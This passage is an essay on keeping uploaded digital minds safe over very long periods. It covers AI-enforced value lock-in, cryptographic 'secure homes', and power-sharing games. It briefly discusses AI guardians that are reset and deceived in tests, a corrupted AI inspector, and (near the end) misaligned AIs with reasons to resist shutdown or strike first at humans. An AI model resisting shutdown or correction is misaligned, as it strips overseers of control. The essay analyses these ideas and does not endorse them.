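In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, where he works, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, puts it in charge of AI police and soldiers, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working AIs learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander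 Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. A country could use the same method at home, and two countries could use it to make a treaty binding if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

MacAskill also describes ways for values to last without a constitution. Rulers might live forever, as software or through medicine. If Stalin could have uploaded himself in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could design successors who shared their values and a population that sincerely approved of its rulers and needed no surveillance. People might also alter their own minds so they could never lose a belief. This technique could make permanent either a keeper's concern for uploads or a fanatic's hatred of them.

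A regime need not have all these tools at the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who were secure for ten years could use them to become secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It is a version of the falling hazard rate, and it works only if the risk in each period stays small as the periods grow longer. If each period carried a 5 percent chance of failure, the leaders would have about a 42 percent chance of lasting the 17 periods needed to pass a million years.

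He is not confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it reasonably likely that events within the lifetimes of people alive today will have such effects. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI progress, will begin in the next ten years.

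### Testing the scheme on one clause

Suppose Hanna's republic asks an AI-run institution to preserve a single rule for ever: no digital mind may be run against its will.

The sentence is easy to store, at 43 bytes, but the drafters also have to preserve what they meant by it. If Hanna agreed last year to be run, does that agreement still count, and does it bind a copy of her? If she is paused, nobody can ask what she wants without running her first. Under the scheme in *AGI and Lock-In*, the drafters would discuss hundreds of such cases with an AI judge, and the institution would store that judge along with the transcripts.

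In some cases, a stored judge would work better than a stored sentence. A firm could edit a copy of Hanna until she longs to check bridge drawings all day, then run her with her enthusiastic consent. The clause, read literally, allows this. A judge who had spent months with the drafters would know that they wrote it to prevent this kind of thing.

The judge could do less about what the drafters left out. The clause gives some protection against capture but none against loss. The government could delete Hanna or leave her paused for ever without breaking it, and a ministry short of electricity could switch off every upload in the country. A good judge might notice the gap, but filling it would mean adding to the rule, which the institution exists to stop its judges from doing.

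The drafters were thinking of minds like Hanna, who has one will. Now suppose that 40,000 years later, engineers build a kind of mind the drafters never imagined, with a million parts that join together and separate every few seconds. When someone questions the whole mind, it agrees to run, but when they question the parts, a third ask to stop. Those parts merge into others before anyone can act.

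The institution could start a hundred copies of the original judge and brief some on the whole mind first and others on the parts first. If nearly all reached the same ruling, that would be fair evidence of what the drafters would have wanted. If the ruling depended on what the judges heard first, Finnveden and colleagues would treat that as a warning sign, because by the judges' own standards the order should not matter. The institution could also describe the ruling to a judge who had not studied the case and ask whether it broke the rule. This check is hard to use, though, because a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

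If the judges still disagreed, the paper's advice would be to choose an option that may not be ideal but is clearly not a catastrophe. That is easy before any such minds exist, because the institution can forbid people to make them. It is much harder once there are millions of them, because running them may override the will of many parts, while pausing them indefinitely is a loss for all of them.

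Enforcing the clause would also take more effort than staying in power. According to the paper, a dominant institution might only have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling space without permission. To enforce this clause, it would have to know what was running on every computer powerful enough to hold a mind, since one stolen copy in a private basement would break the rule. AI inspectors would be numerous and tireless, unlike the volunteers proposed in the 2011 forum scheme. But they would need access to every upload's hardware, so one corrupted inspector could do what the clause forbids.

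The rule may even apply to the guards. If the judges and inspectors have interests, starting them from storage, resetting them and deceiving them in tests may mean running digital minds against their will. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that such treatment would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that AI systems might also matter morally. They think it may be possible to design AIs that this treatment would not harm. The republic would have to know that its guards were of this kind, and it would probably have to rely on other AIs to find out. It could use an emulation of one of the drafters as its judge only if that person had agreed to the job and could resign.

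### Cost and competition

Hanson has criticised lock-in twice. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality is nowhere near enough for either stable values or world domination. He notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it still becomes unusable over time. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete with each other. Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would sit in a separate module that nothing else could disturb, as some people imagine.

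*AGI and Lock-In* has an answer to part of this. Resets, supervision and votes are meant for AIs whose values are not in a separate module, and past firms and nations had no way to restore their founders from backups. Hanson's point about software is harder to dismiss. Old programs usually fail because the machines and programs around them change. To avoid that, an institution must either keep its surroundings fixed too or rewrite its guardians and risk new errors each time.

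Hanson also doubts that any single organisation will take over the world. He thinks this could happen only if a single AI very quickly became more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks a slower route is possible. If AI speeds up research enough, a developer a few months ahead could soon have the equivalent of a several-century lead. Neither can point to a precedent. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last for ever. Hanna would still be safe for a very long time.

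Hanson also argues that totalitarian control would put a society at an economic disadvantage. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, he responds to Karnofsky's suggestion that a government could keep digital people in a virtual world that automatically reset itself whenever something forbidden was about to change. Hanson expects digital people to do almost all the work in their economy. If a government replaced them with copies from generations ago, the copies would know how to do only the jobs of that earlier time. Spying and restricting news would cost money too, and rebels could avoid detection by speaking indirectly. He expects rival societies without these controls to win.

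Hanson makes an exception for a world government, or for places where defence is so much easier than attack that outsiders hardly matter. He worries about both. A commenter who defended the idea of lock-in agreed that it depends on conditions like these, but thought Hanson had overestimated its disadvantages, because a virtual world could reset its inhabitants' minds and still keep the results of their research.

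This argument is a problem for kind institutions as well as cruel ones. If uploads that are allowed to refuse work are less profitable than those that aren't, a republic also gives up profit by respecting Hanna's will, while its rivals do not. The size of this loss depends on whether forced labour is profitable, which Hanson doubts and Caplan thinks possible.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history, and describes his original discussion of it as hand-wavy. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he expects technology to reduce or remove most causes of instability, including governments' limited knowledge of what is going on. Governments may also stop wanting change if there is less left to improve. But he sees no particular reason why technology would end competition between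 societies, since digital societies could still attack one another. Competition might still end if one power pulled far ahead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and kept to their agreement, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

He therefore describes three possible futures. In one, governments lock in whatever they choose. In another, military competition continues, and whoever works hardest and fights best fills the galaxy. In the third, societies remain free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately keep them that way. In the first future, Hanna's clause could last for millions of years if the right government chose to lock it in. In the second, it would survive only if it helped her protectors compete, or at least did not hold them back. In the third, nobody could predict what would happen to it.

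A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether competition between AI institutions would amount to natural selection. If several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another or created new institutions, their values might evolve as life on Earth has. Even if each institution preserved its own purpose perfectly, the overall mix of values would still change as some institutions grew and others disappeared.

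*AGI and Lock-In* contains a partial reply. AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources and fighting wars whatever their ultimate goals, in which case selection would do little to favour one goal over another. An institution devoted to art could build the same weapons as one devoted to conquest and turn to art later. But this reply only works for goals that can be postponed, and the clause about digital minds restricts what an institution may do in the meantime. It forbids a protector from forcing captured minds to design weapons or copying an unwilling expert a million times, which an enemy without the clause could do. The protector would not be at a disadvantage if willing workers or AIs with no interests could do the same jobs as efficiently. Otherwise, the clause could last only if the protector had no serious rivals or its rivals were bound by the same rule.

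### Cruel rules and permanent mistakes

Every technique in this scheme would preserve a cruel rule as well as a kind one. An institution could store the clause "owners may run their digital minds as they please", train judges to interpret it faithfully, reset any judge that began to feel pity, and continue this way for a million years. The optimists' argument weakens the claim that every protector eventually fails, but it also implies that captors could last just as long.

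Karnofsky points out that a society without lock-in could still adopt it at any time, and that even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. If the yearly chance of this never falls, lock-in is almost certain eventually, just as capture is in the pessimists' argument. The government it preserves may be cruel. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, and that one of them might torture enemies for entertainment.

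Finnveden and colleagues regard permanently bad values as a possible existential catastrophe and do not claim that lock-in would be good, but they add that some stability may be necessary to prevent such a catastrophe. People who want to rule out slavery among digital minds forever also have to make something permanent. In response to a similar idea in MacAskill's book, Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to prevent the wrong values from winning is itself likely to lead to permanent rule.

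Even a well-meaning rule would preserve its drafters' mistakes. Suppose the people who wrote Hanna's clause believed that only uploads of humans can have a will, and trained their judges to think the same. AIs built from scratch might suffer for millions of years under an institution that was doing what its founders wanted. MacAskill's comparison with Madison illustrates the same problem. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped to write stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. His ghost would interpret that constitution faithfully, but few people would now want his views on slavery to be final.

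MacAskill argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, that locking in today's best guesses risks preserving errors that nobody can see yet. He mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and thinks the same may be true of morality.

Drafters could reduce the risk by making the institution stable against everything except a few approved kinds of change, such as democratic votes or careful moral reflection. Those changes could extend the clause to minds that the drafters had overlooked. But a hostile majority could use the same procedure to repeal the clause, which is one of the ways Hanna could lose her protection. The drafters might try to permit only amendments that strengthen the protection, and leave the judges to decide which ones do. Someone would eventually propose letting keepers pause a mind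 in great distress without asking it, and the judges would have to decide whether this was meant to help the mind or to empty the data centre.

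## The case for protection built into the software

Even an institution with perfect judges would still hold Hanna's files, and she would have to hope that it never turned against her. A third group doesn't want to rely on that hope. They want to alter a digital mind's software so that the computer's owner can run the mind only on terms it accepts, whatever the law says and whoever is in power.

Paul Christiano (2021), an AI safety researcher, set out a plan for building protection into the software in *Secure homes for digital people*, starting from the fear that a digital person could be captured. His plan would give the person control over their own surroundings and sensations, and would stop anyone from copying or rewinding them without permission. He expects it to remain too expensive for most digital people, and hopes that they will have other reasons to feel safe.

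A commenter asked why digital people shouldn't keep physical control of their own hardware. The reply was that this is the first choice. But digital people who want to talk to each other without long delays would probably live packed together in computing "cities", on machines somebody else owns.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it sits on a disk. To run the file, a computer must decrypt it, and the computer's owner can then read it. Ordinary encryption could therefore protect Hanna while she is paused, but not while she is running.

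Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Suppose Hanna wants a stranger's computer to add 12 and 30. She adds a secret number to each, 500 to the first and 700 to the second, and sends 512 and 730. The computer returns 1,242. Hanna subtracts 1,200 and gets 42, and the stranger has learned neither her numbers nor the answer.

Fully homomorphic schemes can multiply as well as add, and programmers can build any computation from those two operations. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, use a scheme that allows only a limited number of multiplications before the computer has to carry out a slow refreshing step known as bootstrapping. Their scheme cannot divide or take exponentials directly, so they replace those functions with polynomials that are accurate over a chosen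 range of values. They set the range by observing what the model normally does, and add safety margins because some inputs may still fall outside it. In a chatbot, such an input might spoil an answer. In an upload, unusual brain activity might produce something like a seizure, and nobody outside could see it happening.

Someone also has to hold the key. If the computer's owner has it, the encryption protects nothing. If nobody has it, Hanna can never communicate with the outside world. If a friend has it, she depends on the friend. She would do better to hold the key herself, inside a program that the owner can run but cannot take apart.

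### A program that keeps a secret

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Ideally, people who had the rewritten program could learn only what they could find out by running it on different inputs. But as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts, cryptographers proved that no method can achieve this for every program, and they turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation.

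An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two of them are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which rewritten program came from which original. This definition doesn't explicitly require hiding secrets, but Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides as much as any obfuscator could. So if some version of Hanna's program can hide the key, the obfuscated version hides it too.

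The designer still has to prove that such a version exists. Christiano leaves that analysis to the reader as "an easy exercise" and jokes that these are famous last words in cryptography.

### The home and its controller

Under the plan, Hanna first writes a simple virtual home that obeys her. She then obfuscates herself and the home as one program. Finally, she distributes that program and tries to destroy every unprotected copy of herself.

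Inside the home, Hanna controls what she sees, hears and feels. She decides whether to receive a message and whether it appears as a letter, a voice or a visitor in her kitchen. She can visit worlds that other people's computers generate, but she can limit what she experiences there and return home at any time. Nobody else can change her mental state. She has private storage and can pause herself for as long as she likes, or permanently. Christiano thinks the home could use terabytes of memory before it added much to the cost of running a humanlike mind, so it could be fairly luxurious.

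The owner of the computer keeps Hanna's current state as an encrypted file. An obfuscated program, the controller, contains the secret key. Each time the owner wants to move Hanna forward, he gives the controller the file and a new input, and the controller does the following:

1. It checks that the file carries a valid signature made with the secret key.
2. It decrypts the file to recover Hanna's state, S[t].
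3. It runs one step of the program, C, which turns the state and the input into a new state and an output: (S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t]).
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It gives the owner the new file and the output.

The owner never sees Hanna's state. If he changes even one bit of the file, the signature no longer matches and the controller will not run it. He therefore cannot edit her so that she enjoys her work, or connect her to a source of pain. The obfuscated program need not be larger for a longer life, because the same controller runs at every step. Theorists have also found ways to obfuscate long-running programs directly. According to Jain, Jin and colleagues, in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, the size of the obfuscated program depends on the size of the input and not on the running time.

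This protection would be pointless if encryption ended consciousness. The essay *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that it probably would not, using a thought experiment from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the decryption key lies beside the computer, encryption is only one more layer of software between the hardware and the mind. Moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference, and neither should moving it a light year away or destroying it. Hanna's key stays inside her controller, so her case depends only on the first part of this argument, which is the easiest to accept. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm could reproduce a particular person's experience. If that is right, there are no conscious uploads to protect,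 encrypted or not.

### What it would cost

In 2021 Christiano guessed that obfuscation makes a program about 10 billion times slower. On hardware that would otherwise run Hanna at human speed, one second of her life would take more than 300 years. He therefore suggested obfuscating only the controller and running the rest of her under homomorphic encryption, which he guessed would eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. The owner's computer would supply a proof that it had done the work correctly, and the controller would check the proof before decrypting anything.

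He hoped to reduce the extra computation further because the software only has to hide the brain's state from the owner, who may know that the computer is simulating a brain. He would not have been surprised if a protected mind eventually ran at half the speed of an unprotected one, but he also thought a slowdown of 10 or 10,000 times quite plausible.

Homomorphic encryption has not yet reached his figure. *FHECore* (2026) puts the current slowdown at 100 to 100,000 times, even for simple functions. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on 128 encrypted tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing them took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one chip would need very roughly a hundredth of a second, so the slowdown is about 10,000 times. For the same model and input length,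 Fan and colleagues had needed 366.4 seconds on one H100, and an older design they adapted for comparison took 1,651.9 seconds.

If hardware could run an unprotected Hanna at 1,000 times human speed, a 10,000-fold slowdown would leave her at a tenth of human speed, making her more exposed to political upheaval. She would also need far more storage. *Rosemary* (2026), a paper on hardware for homomorphic encryption, gives a memory overhead of 1,000 to 100,000 times, so a mind that filled a petabyte would need between one and 100 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

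Protecting an upload is also harder than the task in these tests. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's words but not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An upload's equivalent would be the strengths of the connections between its neurons, which hold its memories and character, so those would have to be secret too. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server's operator may try to read the user's words but will still follow the protocol, which a captor would not do.

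Obfuscation is much further behind. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that their method speeds up one step of an earlier one by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, a 36-digit number, but they still describe obfuscation as "far from practical". The podcast newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only sixteen possible inputs, so a short table could list all its outputs.

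The prototype was also incomplete. In a talk on *Diamond iO*, Suegami (2025) said that the prototype encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, that nobody could prove one of its components secure, and that its security settings might be too optimistic. The 2026 roadmap in *Machina iO*, by PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind this work, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input. Work on checking proofs inside an obfuscated program, which Hanna's controller would have to do, was due to start only after that.

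There is some reason to expect progress. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (2025), Suegami and Bottazzi want to run confidential programs on the Ethereum blockchain. They divide the work much as Christiano does, using homomorphic encryption for most of it, along with a proof of correctness and one small obfuscated circuit. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), the cryptographer Chris Peikert wrote that homomorphic encryption had become many orders of magnitude faster in its first decade, and that obfuscation would probably improve in a similar way. An upload expecting to live for a million years could wait for that, but it would need some other protection in the meantime.

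### Why encryption cannot stop rewinding

The controller has no memory apart from the file it receives. If the owner saves a copy of Hanna's encrypted state on Tuesday, the signature will still be valid on Friday, and the controller will run the copy again. The owner can also make a thousand copies of the file and give each a different input. Christiano points out that no classical computer can prevent this, because any information it holds can be copied and used again.

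Rewinding gives an interrogator as many first attempts as he likes. Suppose he wants Hanna to reveal her private key, and her chance of giving in to any one approach is 1 in 100,000. He poses as her daughter, then as a rescuer, then as a technician with an urgent repair. After each failure he restores the saved state, so she never becomes suspicious. After a million attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 99.995 percent. He can save the state in which she gave in and use it to push her further. He may also know things she told him in a conversation she no longer remembers.

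A commenter described an attack that doesn't require rewinding. Someone who collected enough of Hanna's words could train an AI to imitate her, then rehearse on the imitation until they knew what would persuade her. Hanna could make the imitation less accurate by saying less to strangers, but that would also make lasting friendships difficult.

### Enforcing a single timeline

To stop rewinding, something outside the file has to remember what has already happened. Christiano describes three ways to do this.

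The simplest scheme uses trusted hardware, a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and follows fixed rules even when its owner wants otherwise. The device keeps a counter, signs each input together with the current count, and then adds one. Suppose Hanna has reached step 500. The owner types "Good morning", and the device signs the message with the number 500 and moves on to 501. If he later restores her to step 500 and tries "Your daughter is here", he needs a signature that joins the new message to the number 500. The device will never produce one because its count has passed 500, so the controller will not run.

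Hanna could still copy herself deliberately by naming a second device, with its own counter, for the new copy to obey. A trusted third party could also do the signing over a network, but every message would then have to make a round trip. Under either arrangement, the owner can still repeat an experience exactly by giving the controller the same old state and the same signed message, as often as he likes. He learns nothing new from this, but if a repeated experience counts again morally, each repeat of a painful hour harms Hanna again.

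The second method needs only a very simple device, which holds two secrets and can reveal either one but never both. A trusted manufacturer makes large numbers of them, and Hanna's controller always has a list of the 100 it will use for its next step. The owner supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. The controller then applies a hash function, which scrambles the input and serial numbers into a string of 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the owner must take from the corresponding device, and the controller moves forward only when it has all 100 correct secrets. If the owner rewinds and tries a different input, at least one bit will almost certainly change, and he will need a secret that the corresponding device can no longer reveal.

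At one input a second, Hanna would use more than three billion devices a year, though she could receive her messages in batches. She would also need more than 100 devices per step, because an attacker who searched for two inputs with the same 100-bit string could expect to find a pair after roughly 2⁵⁰ tries (about a million billion), which present computers can do.

Christiano's third method replaces the trusted device with a quantum computer, which the controller does not have to trust. It works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The quantum computer holds two numbers at once, in a superposition. Both numbers give the same result under a certain function, and finding the pair by ordinary calculation is extremely hard. Measuring the state reveals one number and makes the other unrecoverable. Before each step, the controller makes the quantum computer change its secrets irreversibly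 and prove that it has done so. An old copy of Hanna would ask for secrets that no longer exist. To make a permitted copy, the quantum computer would expand 100 secrets into 400, use up 200 to prove it had done this correctly, and give 100 to each Hanna.

He thinks the idea has at least an 85 percent chance of working but calls it much sketchier than the rest, since it needs new analysis from an expert. It would also fail against a quantum computer large enough to run all of Hanna and her home in superposition, and he expects such machines to exist eventually.

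Another commenter proposed using a public blockchain, a shared record that takes a great deal of computing to fake. Hanna would regularly post her name and a fingerprint of her current state, wait until others had added many entries, and refuse to continue if she saw too many posts from other versions of herself. This would limit the number of different Hannas, but not the number of exact duplicates. The scheme would also work only if the blockchain lasted. As computers improved, a captor could fake old entries more easily, and might convince a stored Hanna that the year was still 2060.

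### How the scheme would age

The best argument for this approach is that mathematical facts do not change. The republic could lose a war in any year, but a code that is truly impossible to break with any feasible computer will still be so in a million years. Hanna would take one large risk at the start instead of facing the same risk every year.

She cannot know whether she has won that bet, because nobody has proved that homomorphic encryption is secure. The security of obfuscation is even less certain, because quantum computers would break the versions that rest on the best-studied assumptions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call it an open question whether any version can resist quantum computers. The candidates built on lattices, the mathematical structures that cryptographers usually use for quantum resistance, all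 rely on new assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of these. Christiano's third method would need obfuscation that quantum computers cannot break.

Hanna could move to a stronger code if hers proved weak, just as a government can replace weak locks, but she could not re-encrypt a copy that somebody stole a century earlier. The thief can keep the file and wait for the code to be broken. One breakthrough at any time in the future would expose every old copy encrypted with that code.

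Hanna's home may also contain ordinary programming errors. An attacker could send it trillions of malicious messages in search of one that makes it leak her code. Christiano thinks such an attack would succeed with today's software engineering unless the home were extremely simple, but he expects that writing a secure home will eventually be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. If somebody found an error after Hanna had moved in, nobody outside could repair it unless she accepted an update, and a captor could disguise an attack as an update.

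Even if the software were flawless, someone might persuade Hanna to hand over her own code. She could build the home so that she cannot read that code, but a persuasive captor might still find another way to harm her. Over thousands of years she would meet many persuasive people, some perhaps far more intelligent than she is.

Copies made before she moved in would have no protection. Technicians must have her brain scan before it is encrypted, and one of them could keep a copy. Suegami and Bottazzi describe a way for several parties to carry out the obfuscation together so that it stays secure if at least one of them is honest, but this would not help if somebody had already copied the scan. The quantum method has a similar gap, since a thief with an early copy could set up a new quantum secret for each duplicate. Still, it is much easier to find an institution that will be honest for a week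 than one that will be honest forever.

The makers of trusted hardware are institutions too, and Hanna would depend on them for much longer than a week. Researchers with physical access to commercial trusted hardware have repeatedly extracted secrets from it, sometimes with cheap equipment. A captor would have that access for as long as he held the data centre. Devices also wear out, and Hanna needs the manufacturer's signature to recognise a genuine replacement. If the company closes without a successor, her last device will eventually fail and she will stop. Anyone who steals the company's signing key can build a false device that resets its counter whenever they like. The company could split the key among several custodians, but Hanna would then depend on those custodians.

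### Deletion, pausing and isolation

The scheme does not require anyone to run Hanna. The owner can delete her file or store it for ever without running it. One commenter thought this made the protection useful only against an unusual enemy, one who would torture or enslave a mind but would not switch it off. The reply was that an enemy with nothing to gain from Hanna would have no reason to run her. A company could not offer cheap hosting and then secretly profit from forced labour, so it would have less reason to acquire her file.

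The same commenter noticed that a single timeline also makes backups nearly useless. The controller cannot distinguish running last year's backup from an attempt to rewind. The backup will run only if someone feeds it every signed input Hanna has received since, in the same order, until it catches up. A friendly data centre operator could keep that record in several cities, but a hostile one would not share it. If the trusted device were destroyed before Hanna had named another, she could not continue past the end of even a complete record.

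Hanna could allow an exception if several trusted parties certified that her latest version was gone. She would then lose everything since the backup, perhaps ten years of her life, and anyone who corrupted those parties could reset her to an earlier version. Sandberg and Armstrong's method of surviving for ever by keeping more and more copies would work only if she accepted that risk or if every copy stayed exactly up to date.

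If Hanna refused all contact with a captor, she would be alone. One commenter compared this to solitary confinement and suggested it would itself be a horrible way to live. In normal times, two people in separate secure homes could hold a call that felt like sitting in the same room, and they could check each other's identity with their private keys. Under a captor, the call would travel over his network, and he could cut it off. If Hanna brought a friend's program into her own home, the friend would have to either trust her completely or stay in a secure home within hers, where the protections of both homes would slow the friend down. Another commenter suggested that she could create companions, perhaps from a modified copy of herself, but they would be imprisoned too. She could also pause herself until things improved, but she would have to decide when to wake up and check, and the captor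 would control what she found.

To prevent deletion and endless pausing, a commenter suggested an outside agency that would check whether every host was still running the minds in its care and punish those that were not. The minds would then depend again on an outside protector, which the software was supposed to replace. The agency would also find it hard to inspect anything, because obfuscation would hide a sadist's private torture chamber as well as it hid Hanna's kitchen. A government that allowed everyone to use obfuscation could no longer know what people were running on their own computers.

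### Which captures become losses

If no one breaks the cryptography and no unprotected copies survive, the scheme changes what happens to Hanna in each of the four scenarios where her protection ends.

| What happens | Without a secure home | With a secure home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new regime leases her to firms | Capture, since firms can reset her every evening | She can refuse to work, and the firms may delete or shelve her |
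| A foreign army takes the data centre | Capture, or loss if the guards erase her first | The army can destroy or ignore her, but cannot edit her |
| The ministry turns hostile | Capture by the people who hold her passwords | Deletion, an endless pause or isolation |
| The trust goes bankrupt | Loss, or capture if a liquidator sells the drives | Loss, unless a buyer is willing to run her on her terms |

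The guards benefit most in the second case. They no longer have to erase Hanna to keep her from the enemy, so they can leave her running, and she may survive if the conquerors are decent. For anyone who thinks loss is better than capture, this is a large improvement, though it doesn't make her protector last longer.

Protection built into the software would cover only some digital minds. An AI company that trains a mind from scratch has to read and change it constantly, so the company could not use encryption to lock itself out until training was over, and it might never want to.

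It also would not remove all of a captor's power over the minds inside secure homes. He can still threaten to delete Hanna unless she checks bridge drawings. She can refuse, but he can make the same threat to every upload in the building and keep only those frightened enough to comply.

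## The case for giving digital minds power of their own

People who hold the fourth position think a promise to protect somebody lasts only while breaking it would hurt whoever made it. They would therefore give digital minds property, enforceable contracts, votes, or work that others cannot easily replace. A captor can bully the uploads in his building one at a time because he doesn't need any of them. If he needed their work, rented the building from them, or had to win their votes, he would lose something by threatening them.

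### Promises that a ruler can break

Suppose Hanna's republic wants uploads to move in, bring their savings and pay taxes, so it promises never to seize their files. Before they arrive, it has good reason to mean this, because a bad reputation would keep them away. Once they have arrived, it holds both their money and their files, and it could profit by seizing them. Uploads who foresee this will stay away, even if the republic never meant to break its promise. This is a commitment problem, because the republic would be better off if it could make itself unable to break its word. A stronger government makes the problem worse, because it can use the same police, soldiers and control of the data centre that protect Hanna from thieves to seize her.

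The kings of seventeenth-century England had this problem when they borrowed money. They forced rich subjects to lend to them, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who got in the way. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying much of what he owed. In their 1989 article *Constitutions and Commitment*, the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, largely solved the problem. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament represented many of the government's lenders. Parliament had also removed two kings in forty years, so later monarchs had reason not to defy it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 because people were now willing to lend.

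A war with France also drove the borrowing, so the figures do not measure trust alone. The new arrangement protected people who already had money that the Crown wanted. Catholics could not sit in Parliament, and the Parliament that secured lenders' rights also barred Catholics from the throne.

### A government and two groups

No outside power forced William to respect the new limits. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that such limits last only if officials find it in their own interest to obey them. He treats defending rights as a coordination problem among citizens, and studies it with a game between a sovereign and two groups. The sovereign needs at least one group's support to stay in power. It can wrong either group, and each group then decides whether to resist. If both resist, the sovereign loses power, but if only one does,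 the wrong stands.

The two groups can be humans and digital minds. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the game. A group that resists loses 1. If a wrong stands, its victims lose 5 and the government gains 3.

| What happens | Government | Humans | Digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government respects both groups | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| It wrongs digital minds and nobody resists | 7 | 10 | 5 |
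| It wrongs digital minds and only they resist | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| It wrongs digital minds and only humans resist | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| It wrongs digital minds and both groups resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the digital minds resist, humans get 9 by joining them and 10 by staying out, so they stay out. The digital minds expect this. They would get 4 by resisting alone and 5 by submitting, so they submit, and the government ends up with 7 instead of 4. The government could equally have robbed the humans while the digital minds stayed out.

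The outcome can change if the game is repeated over many years. Suppose each group promises to defend the other, and a group that fails to help can expect no help in future. The government would then gain nothing by wronging either group, so it leaves both alone. If it wrongs the other group anyway, humans lose 1 by keeping their promise, but breaking it leaves the government free to wrong them later. If that happened even one year in ten, they would lose 0.5 a year on average, so keeping the promise makes up for the loss of 1 in two years.

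But the government can also bribe the humans. It gains 3 by robbing the digital minds and can give 1 of that to the humans, who then get 11 in years when the digital minds are robbed and 5 in years when they are robbed themselves. Their average falls below 10 only if they expect to be robbed more than one year in six, so humans who feel sure that the government will never rob them will take the bribe.

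Something like this happened in England. Charles II crushed the Whig party in the early 1680s, and their Tory rivals were content to let him. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. Parliament then drew up a Declaration of Rights that listed James's unlawful acts, which made it easier for both parties to recognise later violations. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses the revolution as a main example of how constitutions often come out of crises.

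Humans and digital minds would need such a list even more than Whigs and Tories did. Most people would probably count deleting Hanna as killing her, but they might disagree about whether the government would wrong her by pausing her for a month or running her at half speed to save electricity. A government could begin with whatever humans object to least. Humans would also have to react quickly, because a fast digital mind could experience years of waiting in the week it took them to organise a strike.

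### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider how humans and capable but misaligned AIs would deal with each other without a government. Humans would like to switch off or reprogram such an AI, because it spends resources on something they don't value. The AI can't achieve its goal if they succeed, so it has a reason to resist. That gives humans more reason to strike early, which gives the AI more reason to strike first.

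Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to do the worst they can to it.

Salib and Goldstein find two faults in the idea of a law against switching off AIs. Humans could not convince anyone that they would keep it, especially as AIs grew more capable. And even if the AIs believed it, the law would prevent conflict in only some versions of the game. Such a right is zero-sum, because it benefits one side only by making the other worse off by the same amount.

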